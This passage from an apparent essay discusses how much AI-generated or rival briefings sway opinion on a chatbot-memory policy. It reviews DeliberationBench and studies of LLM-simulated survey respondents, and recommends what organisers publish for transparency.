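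In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 teams each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. About 400 people took part in each experiment. Together, the experiments showed a small harmful effect, but individually, four showed a clear harmful effect and one a clear beneficial effect. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Reporting the usual margin of error from a single design would therefore have badly understated the uncertainty.

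The teams also rated the quality of each other's designs before seeing any results, but these ratings explained almost none of the variation. So an organiser who asked experts to pick the best of several briefings might get a good one and still not know what results the others would have produced.

Briefings may vary less than these experiments did, because rival briefers would share one question and one set of possible answers, while Huber's teams chose how to create competition and how to measure moral behaviour. But a privacy group and a company's product designers probably care more about the answer than most of those teams did, which could make their briefings differ more.

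### What to do with a sensitive result

The company now has to decide how to use the three levels of support, 44%, 52% and 61%. Their average is the support it would expect if it picked one of the briefings at random, and there is no particular reason to call that the public's informed preference.

Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* describes the same difficulty with question wording. In three experiments in the 1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. According to the article, there is no sensible way to say which figure is the true one. It suggests that people have general attitudes rather than definite preferences. If people's views on chatbot memory are like this, a better briefing would not uncover a true percentage, and the company should report the whole range.

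Reporting a range is honest and takes almost no extra work, but the company still has to release a chatbot with memory on or off. It could look for an option that a majority supports after every briefing, such as asking each user at the start whether to turn memory on.

The company could also keep the sensitive result out of its training data, so that no model learns one team's choice of facts as the public's view. The company's staff or the model's earlier training would then determine the chatbot's position, so it still wouldn't be neutral. Excluding sensitive results also lets the company discard results it dislikes, because it could make almost any result look sensitive by commissioning one extreme briefing. It should therefore decide before the test how to choose the teams and how large a gap counts. The rule should also depend on whether the majority changes, since a proposal with 70%,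 79% and 87% support also varies by 17 points but wins every time.

Further testing can sometimes find the cause. Suppose only the privacy group's briefing mentioned that a court can order the company to hand over stored conversations. The organiser adds this fact to the university's briefing and gives the new version to another 600 people. If 45% of them support memory, compared with 52% for the original version, the added fact probably explains most of the gap between the university's briefing and the privacy group's. The panel can then decide whether everyone should hear it.

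Participants could instead read the other two briefings, discuss them and answer again. If the three groups finish at 50%, 51% and 53%, most of the original gap came from facts that some groups had not yet heard. If they finish at 45%, 52% and 60%, what people read first seems to have a lasting effect. The Finnish team that swapped experts between two halves of a group detected no order effect, but it had only 70 participants.

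### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI models

Comparing rival briefings can show that the choice of briefing matters, but not which briefing influences people in a good way. *DeliberationBench*, published in March 2026, proposes using deliberative polls as the standard for good influence. It compares how people's opinions change after talking to an AI model with how opinions changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. It argues that people who disagree about policy can still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change someone's mind.

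The experiment had 4,088 American participants and used 65 proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

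Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. Chance would produce a relationship this strong about one time in 100 for the questions about chatbots, which came from Meta's forum, and about two times in 100 for the questions about American politics. There was no such relationship among people who talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to be responsible.

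The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not detectably change after the conversations. These differences may be because models agree with their users more than a stranger in a discussion group would.

This difference is not very strong evidence against the models. The rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). Narrowing may also be an unreliable sign of good deliberation. *Deliberative Distortions*, which examined 21 deliberative polls, found only a faint tendency for opinions within small groups to become more alike.

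The researchers assigned the models at random, so the experiment also compares six possible briefers. Overall, it found no significant differences between the models' effects on opinion, which is mildly reassuring for an organiser who has to choose one. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. The results would also have been similar if all six models had the same slant.

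### Why the standard is circular

A deliberative poll has its own briefing. Suppose the briefing for a poll on chatbot memory leaves out court orders, and support rises by 5 points. One model also leaves them out, and its users' support rises by the same amount. Another model mentions them, and its users' support falls. Judged against the poll, the first model passes and the second fails, although the second told people something they would probably have wanted to know.

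*DeliberationBench* acknowledges that experts have to select the information in a poll's briefing, and that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". It says that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll did, and advises against training models to match the polls. Instead, it recommends investigating large differences one by one, especially those that would benefit the company that made the model.

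More than half of the 65 proposals come from the forum that Meta commissioned on chatbots. If that forum's briefing favoured the industry, a model with the same lean would score well on those questions. Many of the shifts that models are supposed to match may also be noise, because few of the forum's American results differed clearly from the control group's. Noise would normally weaken a correlation rather than create one, so the relationship is probably real.

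Rival briefings would make the standard less circular. If the original poll had used three briefings and support had ended at 44%, 52% and 61%, then 55% support among a model's users would be within the range that human briefers produced, while 80% would need an explanation.

### Whether simulated respondents could make the test cheap

Recruiting 1,800 people for every question is expensive. A company could instead tell a language model to answer as a 45-year-old Republican from Ohio, give it one of the briefings, and repeat this for thousands of other simulated people. Like Leike's simulated mini-publics, this would work only if the simulated people responded to a briefing as real people do.

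In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (September 2026), Wali and Tayyab tested whether results depend on the briefing. They used a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters and built a simulated version of each voter from 13 characteristics, such as party, age and income. The simulated voters answered the poll's questions with and without its briefing, and Wali and Tayyab compared the changes in their answers with the changes in the real voters' answers. Two of the five language models answered for all 526 voters, and the other three for 100.

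None of the models reproduced the real changes on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "they just don't know enough".

| Who answered | Average change on a 0–10 scale (positive means more hostile) |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

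Real participants became less hostile, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile. Wali and Tayyab report that three other models' simulated participants also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as real ones. That ratio is probably too high, because one of the five statements is friendly ("they have good reasons") and the averages count agreement with it as hostility. If we reverse-score that item, hostility falls by 0.62 among real participants and by 1.31 among Gemini's simulated ones, about twice as much. GPT-5.1's simulated participants still become more hostile.

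GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which matter more for most briefings, but still moved the wrong way on 12 of 47. Real opinion may have hardly changed on some of these, in which case the direction of its change was partly luck.

In a more worrying experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, a bigger change than the real participants showed after a weekend of deliberation. A company that saw such a change after a real briefing might credit the facts in it, when any text of that length might have had the same effect.

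The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. The real participants also discussed the issues and questioned experts, while the simulated ones only read. The researchers ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and made the models answer with a single number. Newer models that reason before answering may do better, but a company would have to test whether they do.

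Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing what a simulated person reads can change who the model is simulating. If the model is told only to simulate a 30-year-old man, and the man then reads a technical text about exercise, the model may start answering as a serious athlete. Similarly, a briefing full of privacy law might lead the model to simulate a privacy enthusiast instead of an ordinary user. The company would then be comparing two different populations as well as two briefings, without realizing it.

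Lin and colleagues detect this by asking about things that no briefing could change, such as race or citizenship. They then calculate:

½ × the sum of |share after briefing A − share after briefing B| over all the possible answers

Suppose 40% of the simulated people say they are Democrats, 35% Republicans and 25% independents after one briefing, and 52%, 28% and 20% after the other. The result is ½ × (12 + 7 + 5) = 12%, equivalent to about one simulated person in eight changing their answer. Describing each person in more detail often reduced the problem, especially when the details concerned the topic, but adding general details, such as income and marital status, sometimes made it worse.

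A simulation can also look realistic and still get the effect of a text wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple statistical methods did. But their estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on average, twice the error of the simple methods. The errors were largest when the models estimated effects on what people did rather than what they thought. An error that large could hide a real difference between two briefings or suggest one that doesn't exist.

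Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, report slightly better results. Their models reproduced the direction of several effects, but not consistently the size. Simulated people can also be too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a persuader that used only trivial arguments ranked first or second out of six against targets played by language models, but last against a target built on an explicit model of a person's beliefs. A company that relied on simulated readers could therefore overestimate how much a briefing with no substance would persuade real people.

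Simulation is more useful for preparing a test than for replacing it. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) uses simulated answers to try out a questionnaire before real people see it, and keeps those answers out of the final data. An organiser with 30 draft briefings could use simulated readers to look for pairs that might produce different answers, and then test those pairs on people. She should also test some pairs that showed no difference in the simulation, to check whether it missed any. Wali and Tayyab recommend first running a small deliberative poll with real people and comparing the simulation with its results.

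### What to publish

Other people can repeat or challenge a test only if the organiser publishes enough about it.

| What to publish | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Every briefing, with its date | Look for slanted wording and outdated figures |
| The fact pool, with sources | See what each briefing left out |
| Rejected facts, with the reason for each | Judge whether the reasons were good |
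| The model's version, settings and full instructions | Look for a requested slant and run the model again |
| Chat logs | See what individual participants heard |
| Results for each briefing separately | Calculate the briefing sensitivity themselves |

The list of rejected facts is probably the easiest to forget, but critics are most likely to find a reason to object there. If the fact about court orders was rejected as "too technical for participants", a privacy group can write a two-sentence version and ask for another test.

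*DeliberationBench* prints everything the researchers told the models and the participants, and links to its code and data. The suggested opening message told the model that the user was taking part in a survey about their opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt their answers to an imagined researcher, so this sentence might have affected the conversations. Because the instructions are published, another team could remove the sentence and run the experiment again.

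The organiser should publish the briefing and the fact pool before the exercise starts, while there is still time to correct them. In the British nuclear consultation, the ruling against the material came a year after the public had read it. Early publication lets campaigners prepare replies and send them to participants, but participants in most exercises can read the news anyway.

Chat logs are harder to publish because people tell chatbots private things. Someone discussing memory might mention an illness or a violent partner, and removing her name may not hide who she is. The organiser can ask participants for permission in advance and let independent researchers read the full logs under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could then publish how many participants heard about court orders and in what words, without publishing anyone's conversation.
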